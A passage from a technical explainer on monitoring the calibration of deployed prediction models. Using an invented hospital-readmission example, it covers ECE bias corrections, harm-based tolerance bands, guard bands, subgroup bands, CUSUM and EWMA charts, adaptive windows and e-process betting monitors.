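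The correction removes only part of the bias, because the observed rates already contain noise and the noise the method adds raises the average gap by less than the original noise did. In the example with 1,000 predictions, the correction lowers the expected ECE from 0.032 to about 0.018, when the true value is 0. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* itself calls the method heuristic. For squared gaps, a better correction is to subtract ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) from the squared gap in each bin, which removes the bias in that bin entirely.

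The best estimator also depends on how miscalibrated the model is. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared seven estimators and found that a debiased one, with equal numbers of cases in each bin, was among the least biased for perfectly calibrated models. In simulations of more realistic, miscalibrated models, an estimator that sets the number of bins automatically did better. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by fitting a correction to some of the data and measuring how much the correction improves predictions on the rest. A poorly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, so the risk for an operator is missing real miscalibration.

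The other remedy is to keep ECE as it is and change the limit. The operator takes the month's predictions, simulates an outcome for each using its predicted probability, and calculates ECE. Repeating this several thousand times shows how high ECE gets by chance. For the 1,000 evenly spread predictions, it exceeds about 0.045 in 5% of samples, so 0.045 would be the limit for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The simulation accounts for the sample size, the bins and the spread of the predictions, and the operator can rerun it whenever these change.

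This is safer than judging calibration by the debiased estimate. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests using the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often, and recommends using the debiased one instead. But *T-Cal* (2022) found no clear relation between debiased squared ECE values for image classifiers and the results of a formal test.

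### Limits based on harm

The simplest way to set limits is to take last year's monthly O/E ratios and allow two standard deviations on either side of their mean. In the running example, this gives a calibrated model a band of about 0.87 to 1.13, but it gives a model with a steady O/E of 1.30 a band of about 1.15 to 1.45, which excludes the correct value of 1. ValidMind's *CalibrationCurveDrift*, a monitoring test for operators, also compares a model with its past, reporting the percentage change in each bin between a reference dataset and current data. Like PITMonitor, it can miss an error that was there from the start.

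The alternative is to work out when miscalibration would lead to a worse decision. Suppose a return to hospital costs £4,000. A phone call after discharge costs £34 and prevents 10% of returns, and a home visit costs £126 and prevents 30%. (These figures are invented.) For patients with a true risk p, the expected cost per patient is

- 4,000p if the hospital does nothing
- 34 + 3,600p if it phones
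- 126 + 2,800p if it visits

Phoning is cheapest when p is between 8.5% and 11.5%. The model predicts 10% for everybody, so the hospital phones everybody, and this stays the best choice as long as the true O/E is between 0.85 and 1.15. This gives a reason for using those values as the declared limits.

The loss is small just outside the limits. At a true O/E of 1.20, the hospital loses £4 per patient, or £8,000 a month, by phoning when it should visit. At 1.50 it loses £56,000 a month. An unnecessary phone call wastes less, so the true O/E would have to fall to 0.75 before the hospital lost £8,000 a month from such calls. Limits derived from harm need not be symmetrical around 1, so a hospital prepared to lose up to £8,000 a month could declare a band of 0.75 to 1.20.

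If predictions vary between patients, errors matter most near the threshold for action, as with the heart-attack model described earlier. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20% and the model doubles the true odds, patients with a true risk between 11% and 20% receive treatment they otherwise would not. Riley, Snell and their co-authors advise setting such thresholds with clinical experts and patient groups, who can weigh the benefits and harms of each option.

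Chen and Li give an exact example in which the true probability was 0.694, but Jev reported 0.84 through one interface and 0.97 through another. A wrong answer carried a loss of 1 and declining carried a loss of 0.10, so it made sense to answer only at a probability of 0.90 or more. The report of 0.84 led to declining, which was the right choice, while the report of 0.97 led to an answer with an expected loss of 0.306. Chen and Li also prove that acting on a wrong probability adds at most twice the error to the expected loss, and at most the error itself if the only effect is to switch between answering and declining. An operator can therefore start from the largest acceptable added loss and calculate the largest acceptable error.

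It is hard to find one measure that both limits such losses and is easy to estimate. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that ECE is informative for decisions but impossible to estimate from data in many practical cases. They propose Cutoff Calibration Error, the largest total error over any interval of predicted probabilities, such as all predictions above 20%. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that this measure's guarantee covers only users whose response moves in one direction as the predicted risk rises, such as a doctor who treats everyone above a threshold. An operator with one known threshold can more simply declare an O/E band for patients whose predictions are close to it.

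### Testing against a tolerance

Standard calibration tests check for any departure from perfect calibration. The best known, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compares observed with expected events in each. With enough data, such a test will reject almost any real model. If the hospital's true O/E were 1.03, which is harmless, a test on 100,000 patients at the usual 5% level would reject the model almost nine times in ten. On 100 patients, the same test would miss a true O/E of 1.50 more than half the time.

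*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) formulates the problem as a tolerance test, which checks whether a model's calibration error is at most a fixed threshold τ. For the hospital, the hypothesis would be that the true O/E lies between 0.85 and 1.15. More data then makes the verdict more reliable without making the standard stricter. To adapt the ECE simulation, the operator only has to draw the imaginary outcomes from the worst probabilities it would tolerate instead of from the model's own predictions.

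A declaration should name the calibration test and its settings, because both can change the result. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, applied the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to a cohort of 70,000 patients and found that the result changed with the number of groups. Ebrahim also simulated data-entry errors in samples of 1,000 patients. Ten corrupted records raised the false-alarm rate of another common test, Stukel's score test, from 5% to 63%, although the model was correct for the other 990 patients. The declaration should therefore also explain how staff will check suspicious records.

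### Guard bands

Laboratories face a similar problem when they check manufactured parts. Suppose a shaft must be between 9.95 and 10.05 mm thick, and the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.01 mm. A shaft that measures 10.045 mm might be too thick, so a cautious laboratory accepts only shafts that measure between 9.96 and 10.04 mm. Measurement scientists call this rule guarded acceptance, and they call the 0.01 mm margin inside each specified limit a guard band. In guarded rejection, the guard band lies outside the specified limits, and the laboratory rejects a shaft only if it measures below 9.94 or above 10.06 mm.

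The hospital can set a guard band for O/E in the same way. At a true O/E of 1.15, the upper limit, the monthly ratio has a standard deviation of 0.071. A guard band of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 0.12, gives a 5% chance of a wrong verdict for a model exactly at that limit. At the lower limit, the guard band is about 0.10.

| Rule for one month | O/E that fails | Calibrated model fails | True O/E of 1.20 fails |
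|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | below 0.95 or above 1.03 | 55% | 99% |
| No guard band | below 0.85 or above 1.15 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Guarded rejection | below 0.75 or above 1.27 | 0.01% | 18% |

A hospital using guarded acceptance presumes that the model is outside its band until the data show otherwise, while one using guarded rejection presumes that it is inside until the data show otherwise. An O/E of 1.10 in one month is not enough to establish either, so the declaration has to specify what staff do until there is enough data to decide.

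One month is too short for guarded acceptance, because a calibrated model would fail more often than not. With about 4,600 patients, or ten weeks of discharges, it would pass at least 90% of the time. The hospital might reasonably use guarded acceptance once a year on all its data, and a rule closer to guarded rejection for its monthly checks. But neither error rate accounts for repeated checking. Farran notes that daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

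Guarded acceptance is rare in work on AI, but *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a version of it. A public authority would fix an acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use, and a statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system would pass only if the upper bound, and not just the estimate, was low enough. The tool measures how often small changes to an input make a classifier go wrong, so calibration would need a different calculation. Separating the two steps applies equally well to calibration, because data can't determine how much error is acceptable. Chen and Li also used a guarded rule, which required Jev to satisfy each of nine relations in at least 95% of cases, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval, and Jev failed all nine.

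More data cannot show that a model meets an error limit if its true error is above that limit. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) calculated how many labelled events a system for filtering intensive-care alarms would need to show that it stayed within its error budget. On the development data, a 10% budget required 500 to 800 events and a 5% budget required 2,000 to 4,000. For one version of the system, no number of events was enough for a 1% budget, because its true error was higher than 1%. An operator should do this calculation before declaring a band.

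### Subgroup bands

A model can be inside its overall band and still be badly wrong for a particular group. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 2,000 monthly patients are 80 or older. The model predicts that 20 of them will return, but 30 do, so their O/E is 1.5. If it predicts 180 returns among the other patients and 170 occur, the overall O/E is 1. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on safety-relevant machine-learning components, distinguishes a guarantee for each situation from a guarantee averaged over all situations. As the previous section showed, the averaged guarantee can fail when the patient mix changes.

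The groups that most need their own band are often small. With 20 expected events a month, the O/E for older patients has a standard deviation of 0.21. If the hospital applied its limits of 0.85 and 1.15 to them every month, a calibrated model would breach the band in about 41% of months. To reduce this to 2.5%, the hospital would have to widen the band to about 0.53 to 1.47, and it could then easily miss an O/E of 1.4. The hospital instead declares the narrow limits and waits until it has data on 2,000 older patients, which takes ten months. It could also add a wide monthly band to catch large errors sooner.

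Using several subgroup bands also produces more false alarms. If the hospital monitored ten separate groups, each with a 2.5% chance of a false breach every month, at least one would breach its band by chance in 22% of months. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the groups solves this, but makes each band wider.

Some groups have too few cases to assess. To show with confidence 1 − δ that an error rate is below α, an operator needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) cases, even if the system makes no errors. With fewer, a system whose true error rate was α would have more than a δ chance of making no errors. The factory inspection study gives 299 cases for an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that confirms a safety check during gallbladder surgery. An error rate of 10% at 90% confidence requires 22 cases, but the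 development data contained only 20 on which experts had disagreed. Under the study's rules, if any group that needs certification is too small, the system never confirms the check for anyone. A hospital could instead withhold the model only from the group it cannot assess, but it should record that choice in the declaration, because a blank subgroup entry could look like evidence that the model works for everybody.

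## Detecting a band exit when outcomes are known

The hospital's monthly check uses a fixed window. Staff compare one month's events with the number the model predicted, then start again from zero. The check is easy to run, but it dilutes an error that begins partway through a month. If the true O/E jumps from 1.00 to 1.50 on the 16th, that month's ratio will average about 1.25. If it jumps on the 25th, the ratio will average about 1.10, and the model will probably pass.

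The methods in this section all compare predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive. For simplicity, the examples count delay from the moment an outcome is available. For returns within 30 days, the hospital would have to add 30 days to each delay.

### Fixed and rolling windows

A rolling window covers the most recent cases. Suppose the hospital recalculates O/E every day for its latest 2,000 patients. If O/E among new patients jumps to 1.50, the ratio for the whole window reaches the limit of 1.15 once 30% of its patients arrived after the change, which takes about 600 patients, or nine days. After a smaller jump to 1.20, it takes about 1,500 patients, or three weeks.

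Daily checks also make the ratio more likely to cross a limit by chance. With the same limits, a calibrated model would breach the band in roughly 10% of months instead of 2.5%. A 500-patient window would detect the jump to 1.50 after only 150 patients, but it would also produce false breaches at the much higher rate calculated earlier.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospitalized covid-19 patients, describes the same trade-off. Small windows keep up with a changing disease but may hold too few patients to support a model, while large ones are slower to reflect the change. The study used a sliding window of 2,000 patients to update its models, a size chosen partly with sample-size formulas for logistic regression.

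An operator can also ignore isolated breaches. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside monitoring design that calculates ECE over a rolling window and reacts only to a "sustained excursion" beyond a tolerance. If the hospital required two consecutive months above 1.15 before raising an alarm, a calibrated model would almost never trigger one. But at a true O/E of 1.20, the average wait for an alarm would rise from 1.3 months to 3.1. Requiring two consecutive daily readings would add much less protection against false alarms, because the readings share nearly all their patients.

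The bedside design compares ECE with its value at validation. Guan and colleagues define model monitoring similarly, treating performance as degraded when a score falls more than a fixed amount below its validation value. Comparing with validation works for a declared band only if the model was inside the band at validation.

A window gives every case inside it the same weight and every older case none. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) reduces the weights gradually instead. If x is this month's O/E, the average z becomes

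z_new = λx + (1 − λ)z_old

With λ = 0.2, the latest month has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The chart raises an alarm when z is more than L standard deviations from its target. *Calibration Toolkit (Slope, EWMA, Governance)*, an online guide for practitioners, suggests λ = 0.2 and L = 3 as a rule of thumb for monthly monitoring. It also advises operators to simulate a known shift in the intercept and measure how long the chart takes to detect it.

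For the hospital, z has a long-run standard deviation of 0.067 × √(0.2/1.8) = 0.022, so the chart's limits are 0.93 and 1.07. At a true O/E of 1.20, z averages 1.04 after one month and 1.07 after two, which is enough for an alarm. But z also crosses the upper limit after about eight months at a true O/E of 1.08, which is inside the declared band of 0.85 to 1.15. This happens because the chart's limits are based only on how much z varies by chance.

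### The calibration CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence of miscalibration case by case, without a fixed window, and falls back toward zero when the evidence favors good calibration. The calibration CUSUM of Franck and colleagues needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so an operator can use it on a model whose inner workings are secret.

The chart compares two explanations of each outcome. In the first, the prediction p is right. In the second, the true probability is

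g(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

This is the correction described earlier, which raises the odds to the power γ and multiplies them by δ. The operator chooses values of δ and γ that represent a miscalibration worth detecting quickly. For example, δ = 2 and γ = 1 mean that the true odds are twice the predicted ones.

Each outcome then receives a weight W, the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the second explanation than under the first:

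- W = ln(g(p) / p) if the event happens
- W = ln((1 − g(p)) / (1 − p)) if it does not

For a prediction of 10% with δ = 2, g(p) = 0.2 / 1.1 = 18.2%. An event has a weight of ln(0.182/0.100) = +0.60, and a non-event has a weight of ln(0.818/0.900) = −0.095. If several outcomes arrive together, the chart adds their weights. The running total is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

with S starting at zero. Suppose a hospital patient returns, which raises S from 0 to 0.60. Six patients who don't return bring it down to 0.03, and a seventh brings it back to zero. If the model is calibrated, there are about nine non-returns for each return, so S keeps falling back to zero. If the odds have doubled, there are only about 4.5, and S climbs.

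| Prediction | Event, δ = 2 | No event, δ = 2 | Event, γ = ½ | No event, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.68 | −0.01 | +2.21 | −0.09 |
| 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.92 | −0.18 |
| 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.05 | −0.64 | −0.18 | +0.92 |

The last two columns are for a chart designed to detect predictions that are too extreme. Setting γ = ½ halves every log-odds, which turns 10% into 25% and 90% into 75%. S then rises when an event follows a low prediction or fails to follow a high one. One corrupted record can have a large effect on this chart. If a data-entry error changes a patient's prediction to 0.01% and the event happens, S rises by 4.6. With δ = 2 and γ = 1, no single outcome can add more than ln 2, or 0.69, to S.

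The Page-Hinkley test, the version of the CUSUM used in drift research, usually takes the average of all observations so far as its reference value. Like PITMonitor, it can therefore miss an error present from the start. Franck and colleagues use the model's predictions as the reference, so their chart can detect such an error.

### Setting the alarm limit

S sometimes rises by chance, so the chart needs a limit. A fixed one would make false alarms more likely at some times than at others, because S starts at zero and because the weights depend on which patients arrive. Franck and colleagues recalculate the limit at every step instead:

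1. They simulate 5,000 outcomes for the current case, using the model's own predicted probability, so these outcomes are calibrated by construction.
2. They calculate W for each one and add it to a simulated S from the previous step, chosen at random from those that had not crossed the previous limit. Negative totals become zero.
3. They set the new limit so that a share α of the 5,000 totals lies above it.

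If the model is calibrated and there has been no alarm yet, the chance of an alarm at the next step is therefore about α. The average run length, the expected number of steps before an alarm, should be about 1/α. Setting the limit by simulation takes a lot of computation when α is very small. For their image study, Franck and colleagues chose α = 0.00001 and simulated 100,000 totals. On average, only one of those totals should lie above the limit, so the limit must have been quite noisy.

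The main simulations used α = 0.005, for which the theoretical average run length is 200 steps, and spread predictions evenly between 0 and 1. With calibrated predictions, average run lengths were between 205 and 234 steps, slightly above 200 because each outcome is yes or no. Doubling or halving the odds or the log-odds reduced the averages to between 14 and 43 steps.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the calibrated runs, a tenth of the false alarms came within the first 26 to 41 steps, about as early as many genuine alarms. The detection times are also favourable to the chart, because δ and γ always matched the miscalibration that Franck and his co-authors introduced. They acknowledge that they did not test what happens when an operator guesses these values wrong.

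An operator also has to decide what counts as a step. If each patient is a step, α = 0.005 would give the hospital about ten false alarms a month. If each day's discharges are a step, it would give about one false alarm every 200 days. In the simulations, moving from one case per step to three cut the average time to detect doubled odds from 37 steps to 20. Detection took more cases (59 instead of 37), but the false-alarm rate per step was the same, so there were fewer false alarms per case.

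### Matching the chart to the band

The choice of δ determines which errors can accumulate on the chart. At a prediction of 10% and δ = 2, the weights balance when 13.75% of patients have the event, which is an O/E of 1.375. At lower event rates, S tends to fall. A model with a true O/E of 1.20 is outside the hospital's band, but the chart would detect it only when a chance cluster of events pushed S over the limit.

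Franck and colleagues note that earlier work treated a doubling or halving of the odds as a meaningful change, and that the choice depends on the subject. The hospital should base its choice on its band. With δ = 1.36, the weights balance at an O/E of 1.15, the band's upper limit. The chart then compares a true rate of 10% with one of 13.1%.

Even this chart doesn't test whether the model is inside its band, because its alarm limit is set for a perfectly calibrated model. The hospital could replace the first explanation with the worst rate it will accept, 11.5%, and compare that with a higher rate such as 15%. The table gives the average number of months each monitor takes to signal too many events when the error begins on the first of a month. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation with a fixed limit. The limits give one false alarm in about 80 months at a true O/E of 1.00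 for the first two monitors and 1.15 for the last.

| True O/E | Monthly check | CUSUM, 10% against 13.1% | CUSUM, 11.5% against 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80 | 80 | almost never |
| 1.08 | 7 | 8 | over 700 |
| 1.15 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| 1.20 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 1.50 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Near the limit of the band, the ordinary CUSUM is hardly better than the monthly check. It detects large errors sooner because it doesn't have to wait for the end of the month. Both give an alarm within a year at a harmless O/E of 1.08, so an alarm from either is a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of a band exit.

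The chart in the last column rarely gives an alarm while the model is inside its band, so its alarms are much better evidence of an exit. But at an O/E of 1.20 it takes 20 months to give one, and the hospital would lose £160,000 in that time on the costs assumed earlier. The hospital could reasonably run both charts, using the faster one as a warning and the slower one to support a decision.

### Why direction matters

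All three monitors in that table look for too many events. A chart that looks for too few would use δ = ½, which at a prediction of 10% gives an event a weight of −0.64 and a non-event a weight of +0.05. If the true odds double, the average weight is −0.075 per patient, so S stays close to zero. This chart becomes even less likely to signal as the model underpredicts more.

Franck and colleagues' image study shows the same thing with a neural network that separates vehicles from animals, like the one described earlier. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers left birds and planes out of both the training and recalibration data. They then monitored the network on 3,500 pictures without birds or planes, followed by 4,000 pictures, half of which showed birds or planes.

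The new pictures began at observation 3,501, and a chart with γ = ½ signalled at observation 3,533, after only about 16 birds and planes had appeared. In a second experiment, the network had seen every category in advance, and the chart stayed below its limit for all 7,500 pictures.

| Chart | Miscalibration it looks for | Detected the change |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 2 | too many vehicles | yes |
| δ = ½ | too few vehicles | no |
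| γ = ½ | predictions too extreme | yes |
| γ = 2 | predictions not extreme enough | no |

The network was overconfident about objects it had never seen, and more of the pictures showed vehicles than it predicted. The other two charts were set up to detect the opposite errors. An operator who doesn't know how a model will fail can run all four charts, but if each has a false-alarm rate of α, the combined rate can be as high as 4α.

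This demonstration used one abrupt change, chosen to be easy to see. Franck and colleagues point out that new kinds of object would probably appear only occasionally at first, which would delay the alarm. They also show that the network has to be calibrated before monitoring begins. With the network's raw scores, S started to climb immediately and never stopped.

### Calibration curves that follow the data

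A CUSUM alarm indicates that something has changed, but S doesn't show how large the error is at each level of risk. In *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (2020), Davis, Greevy and colleagues instead maintain a "dynamic calibration curve". They update it by stochastic gradient descent, a method that changes a model's coefficients slightly after each new outcome.

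A minimal version uses the calibration intercept a and slope b. For a patient with predicted log-odds x, let q be the probability on the current curve and y the outcome. With a step size η, the update is

a_new = a + η(y − q), b_new = b + η(y − q)x

Suppose the curve starts at perfect calibration, η is 0.01, and a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has the event. The curve's value at 10% rises to 10.5%. If the patient had not had the event, it would have fallen to 9.95%.

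A smaller step acts like a longer window. If every prediction is 10%, as at the hospital, a step of 0.01 means the curve in effect averages over about the last 190 patients, and chance moves its value by about 1.5 percentage points either way, which spans the hospital's whole tolerance of 8.5% to 11.5%. A step of 0.001 reduces the movement to about 0.5 points but extends the average to about 1,900 patients, almost a month's worth. Davis and colleagues use an optimized form of gradient descent instead of this fixed step.

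Their system uses adaptive sliding windows to decide when miscalibration has increased. The best-known such method is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of dividing it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the average is stable and shrinks after it changes.

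For n values between 0 and 1, with n₀ in the older part and n₁ in the newer, the simplest form of the test requires a difference of at least

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Suppose the hospital ran ADWIN on its raw outcomes, with a year of history and a false-alarm probability of δ = 0.002 (this δ is unrelated to the one in the CUSUM chart). ADWIN would need about 4,200 patients after the change to detect a rise in the event rate from 10% to 15%. A more sensitive version of the test, which accounts for how much the data vary, would need about 1,800. The CUSUM chart in the last column of the earlier table needs about 1,000, because it is designed to detect a specific error.

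Davis and colleagues apply the windows to miscalibration measured with the curve, which should be less noisy than raw outcomes. But ADWIN's guarantee assumes independent values, and successive readings from a slowly moving curve are not independent. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be estimated by simulation rather than taken from δ.

Davis and colleagues report that their system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. An alert includes the window of recent data that remains after the cut. In the simulations, these windows consisted mainly of cases from after the drift began, which gives an operator a suitable dataset for updating the model. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the group works, the aim was to replace fixed-schedule updates, which are inefficient and sometimes make a model worse.

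The windows test only for increasing miscalibration, but the curve can also reveal an error present since the first day. If the curve stays near 13% at a prediction of 10%, the hospital can compare that value with its upper limit of 11.5%, whether or not anything has changed.

Davis and her co-authors describe this method as suitable for models from a variety of learning algorithms. In her 2019 dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis intends it for any model with a yes-or-no outcome, "regardless of the underlying learning algorithm". Franck and colleagues therefore appear to be wrong when they write that it works only for logistic regression. The misunderstanding may have arisen because fitting a curve to the predictions and outcomes can involve logistic regression, although the predictions can come from any model.

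Later work has monitored other kinds of model. *Emerging algorithmic bias* trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. It then monitored and updated them on cases from 2014 to 2023. It did this monitoring and updating for the patient population as a whole, which it describes as current practice. An operator who has declared subgroup bands needs a separate curve or chart for each band.

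### A running test that stores only totals

Ebrahim offers another way to monitor a model, using a grouped calibration test called EDGE. The operator divides predicted risk into ten groups, with cut points fixed in advance from reference data. For each group, EDGE calculates

r = (O − E) / √V

where O is the number of events, E the number expected, and V the sum of p(1 − p). A group of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10% has E = 20 and V = 18, so 30 events give r = 2.4.

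The Hosmer–Lemeshow test adds up the squares of the ten values. EDGE instead tests for smooth patterns across the groups: an overall shift, a tilt, a bend, and a double bend. The shift and tilt correspond roughly to δ and γ in the CUSUM chart, but δ and γ cannot represent the two bends.

Ebrahim found such an error in a logistic model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. Among 34,994 patients whose data he had not used to build the model, the 10% with the highest predictions had a predicted risk of 16.9% and an observed rate of 15.2%. Patients with predictions of 7% to 11% had risks up to 1.5 percentage points higher than predicted. EDGE's statistic was about 23, of which the shift and tilt contributed only about 2. A standard test of the intercept and slope also rejected the model, but it could not show where the errors were.

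Grouping also limits the effect of corrupted records, because each is grouped with many sound ones. Ebrahim simulated validation data in which ten of every 1,000 records had a reversed input. EDGE gave a false alarm in 8.2% of samples and the intercept-and-slope test in 15.8%, compared with an intended rate of 5% for both.

EDGE needs only O, E, V and the number of patients in each group, which is 40 numbers for ten groups. A new patient changes the totals for one group, so the operator never has to go back to earlier records. In Ebrahim's simulations of a calibrated model, the test gave a false alarm in 4.7% of runs after 10,000 patients and 5.4% after 100,000, close to the intended 5%. The rate stayed near 5% when the monitored patients had a different mix of risks from the reference data. When the calibration slope was 0.8, the test detected the error in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients.

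The totals accumulate from the day of deployment, so a long period of good calibration can hide a recent failure. Suppose the hospital's model is perfectly calibrated for two years and then jumps to an O/E of 1.50. After one bad month, the hospital has seen 5,100 events since deployment instead of the expected 5,000. The difference is 1.5 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The last month alone has 300 events instead of the expected 200, a difference of 7.5 standard deviations.

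An early error can also make a simple test of the total reject a model that is now well calibrated. If the model starts with one month at 1.50 and is perfectly calibrated after that, the test would still reject it at the end of the first year. Ebrahim therefore recommends restarting the totals every month or quarter to follow drift, which again requires choosing a window length. An operator could keep two sets of totals, one since deployment and one for the current period.

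The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, whenever the operator runs it. In Ebrahim's simulation, an operator who tested a calibrated model ten times and acted on the first rejection had a 21% chance of a false alarm. Running each of the ten tests at the 0.5% level reduced this to 3%, but this method requires the operator to know the number of tests in advance.

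## Limiting false alarms when monitoring never stops

Suppose the hospital tests its model every day at the 5% level, using only that day's outcomes. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the hospital can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). On average, the first comes after 20 days. If each daily test instead uses all the outcomes since deployment, false alarms are rarer because successive tests share most of their data. But if the testing never stops, a false alarm is still certain eventually.

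*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often false alarms occur when operators monitor a language model that grades another system's answers. A rolling test of the average, which the paper calls the industry default, gave a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran daily checks for 30 days on input data that had not changed. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200. Like ECE, the index tends to be too high in small samples, and its usual cutoff does not adjust for sample size.

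The hospital could divide its 5% among the tests, as in the previous section, but with no last test the shares have to keep shrinking. If test number t gets 5% / (t(t + 1)), the shares add up to 5% over an endless series of tests. The first test gets 2.5% and the hundredth gets about 0.0005%, so later tests can raise an alarm only on overwhelming evidence. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) compared this rule in simulations with a method based on the bets described below. After 240 monthly checks, the betting method's intervals for the calibration slope were 27% to 34% narrower.

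In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clinical monitoring should use methods with explicit guarantees on error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Betting against the model

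Suppose a gambler thinks the hospital's patients return more often than the 11.5% the band allows. She starts with £1 and bets on every patient. Her money grows by 13.0% if the patient returns and shrinks by 1.7% if not. At a true rate of 11.5%, these bets are fair, because the average gain (0.115 × 13.0%) and the average loss (0.885 × 1.7%) are both about 1.5%. At any lower rate, she loses money on average.

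Her money is an e-process. It is never negative, and under the null hypothesis that the model is inside its band, the expected sum is at most £1 whenever she stops. A large sum is evidence against that hypothesis.

Suppose she stops as soon as she has £20. If her chance of reaching it were more than 5%, her expected money on stopping would be more than 0.05 × £20 = £1, which is impossible under the null hypothesis. Her chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5%, however long she plays. This is an example of Ville's inequality, by which an e-process that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α under the null hypothesis. The hospital can check her money after every patient and raise an alarm when it reaches £20, without deciding in advance how many times to check.

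### A monitor for the band itself

Let p be a patient's predicted risk, y the outcome (1 or 0), and ε the excess risk the hospital will tolerate. The monitor M starts at 1, and each outcome multiplies it by a factor:

M_new = M_old × [1 + λ(y − p − ε)]

The operator chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the patient's outcome. The choice can depend on the prediction for that patient and on all earlier outcomes.

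M is an e-process if each patient's true risk q is at most p + ε. The expected factor is then 1 + λ(q − p − ε), which is at most 1, so M does not grow on average. The factor is smallest when the event does not happen, at 1 − λ(p + ε). Since p is at most 1, keeping λ between 0 and 1/(1 + ε) ensures that M never becomes negative. The proof fails if the operator chooses λ after seeing the outcome, because the operator could then bet only on the patients who returned.

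In the running example, p is 0.10 and ε is 0.015. Suppose the true rate is 13%, an O/E of 1.30. The value of λ that makes M grow fastest is

λ = (0.13 − 0.115) / (0.115 × 0.885) = 0.147

A return then multiplies M by 1.130 and a non-return by 0.983, as in the gambler's bets. The average growth in ln M per patient is

0.13 × ln(1.130) + 0.87 × ln(0.983) = 0.00107

M has to grow from 1 to 20, and ln(20) is 3.00, so an alarm takes about 3.00 / 0.00107 = 2,800 patients, or six weeks of discharges. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 2,300 patients.

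| True O/E | Best λ | Patients needed to reach 20 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.05 | 24,700 | 12 months |
| 1.30 | 0.15 | 2,800 | 6 weeks |
| 1.50 | 0.34 | 540 | 8 days |

Tripling the excess beyond the tolerance cuts the number of patients needed to detect it by a factor of about nine. The monthly check from the previous section would usually detect an O/E of 1.30 within a month, but it would also raise an alarm every other month for a model at 1.15, the edge of the band. M has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm for that model.

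The hospital doesn't know the true O/E in advance, so it can't know the best λ. Betting too much is worse than betting too little. At a true rate of 13%, M takes about 3,100 patients to reach 20 with a λ of 0.10. With a λ of 0.30 it hardly grows, and with even larger bets it shrinks although the model is outside its band. The hospital can estimate λ from earlier outcomes. It can also run three e-processes with the λ values in the table and average them, since an average of e-processes is also an e-process. If only one of the three grows, it has to reach 60 for the average to reach 20, which takes about 3,800 patients at an O/E of 1.30.

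To detect too few events, the hospital can run a second monitor with the factor 1 + λ(p − ε − y). If each monitor has a threshold of 40, the combined chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. If predictions vary between patients, the hospital can replace p + ε with 1.15p, which makes the tolerance relative, as it is in an O/E band.

The guarantee requires every patient's risk, given what is known before the outcome, to be within the tolerance. It does not require outcomes to be independent. This condition on each patient's risk is stricter than requiring an average O/E within the band. The seasonal model described earlier, with an O/E of 1.20 in winter and 1.00 over the year, could legitimately trigger an alarm in winter. A hospital that has declared a band for the yearly average needs a monitor that tests an average.

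### Tracking harm beyond a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) provide such a test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes in the data. The operator chooses a tolerance ε and a loss for each case, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The null hypothesis is that the model's average loss in use is at most ε above its average loss before deployment.

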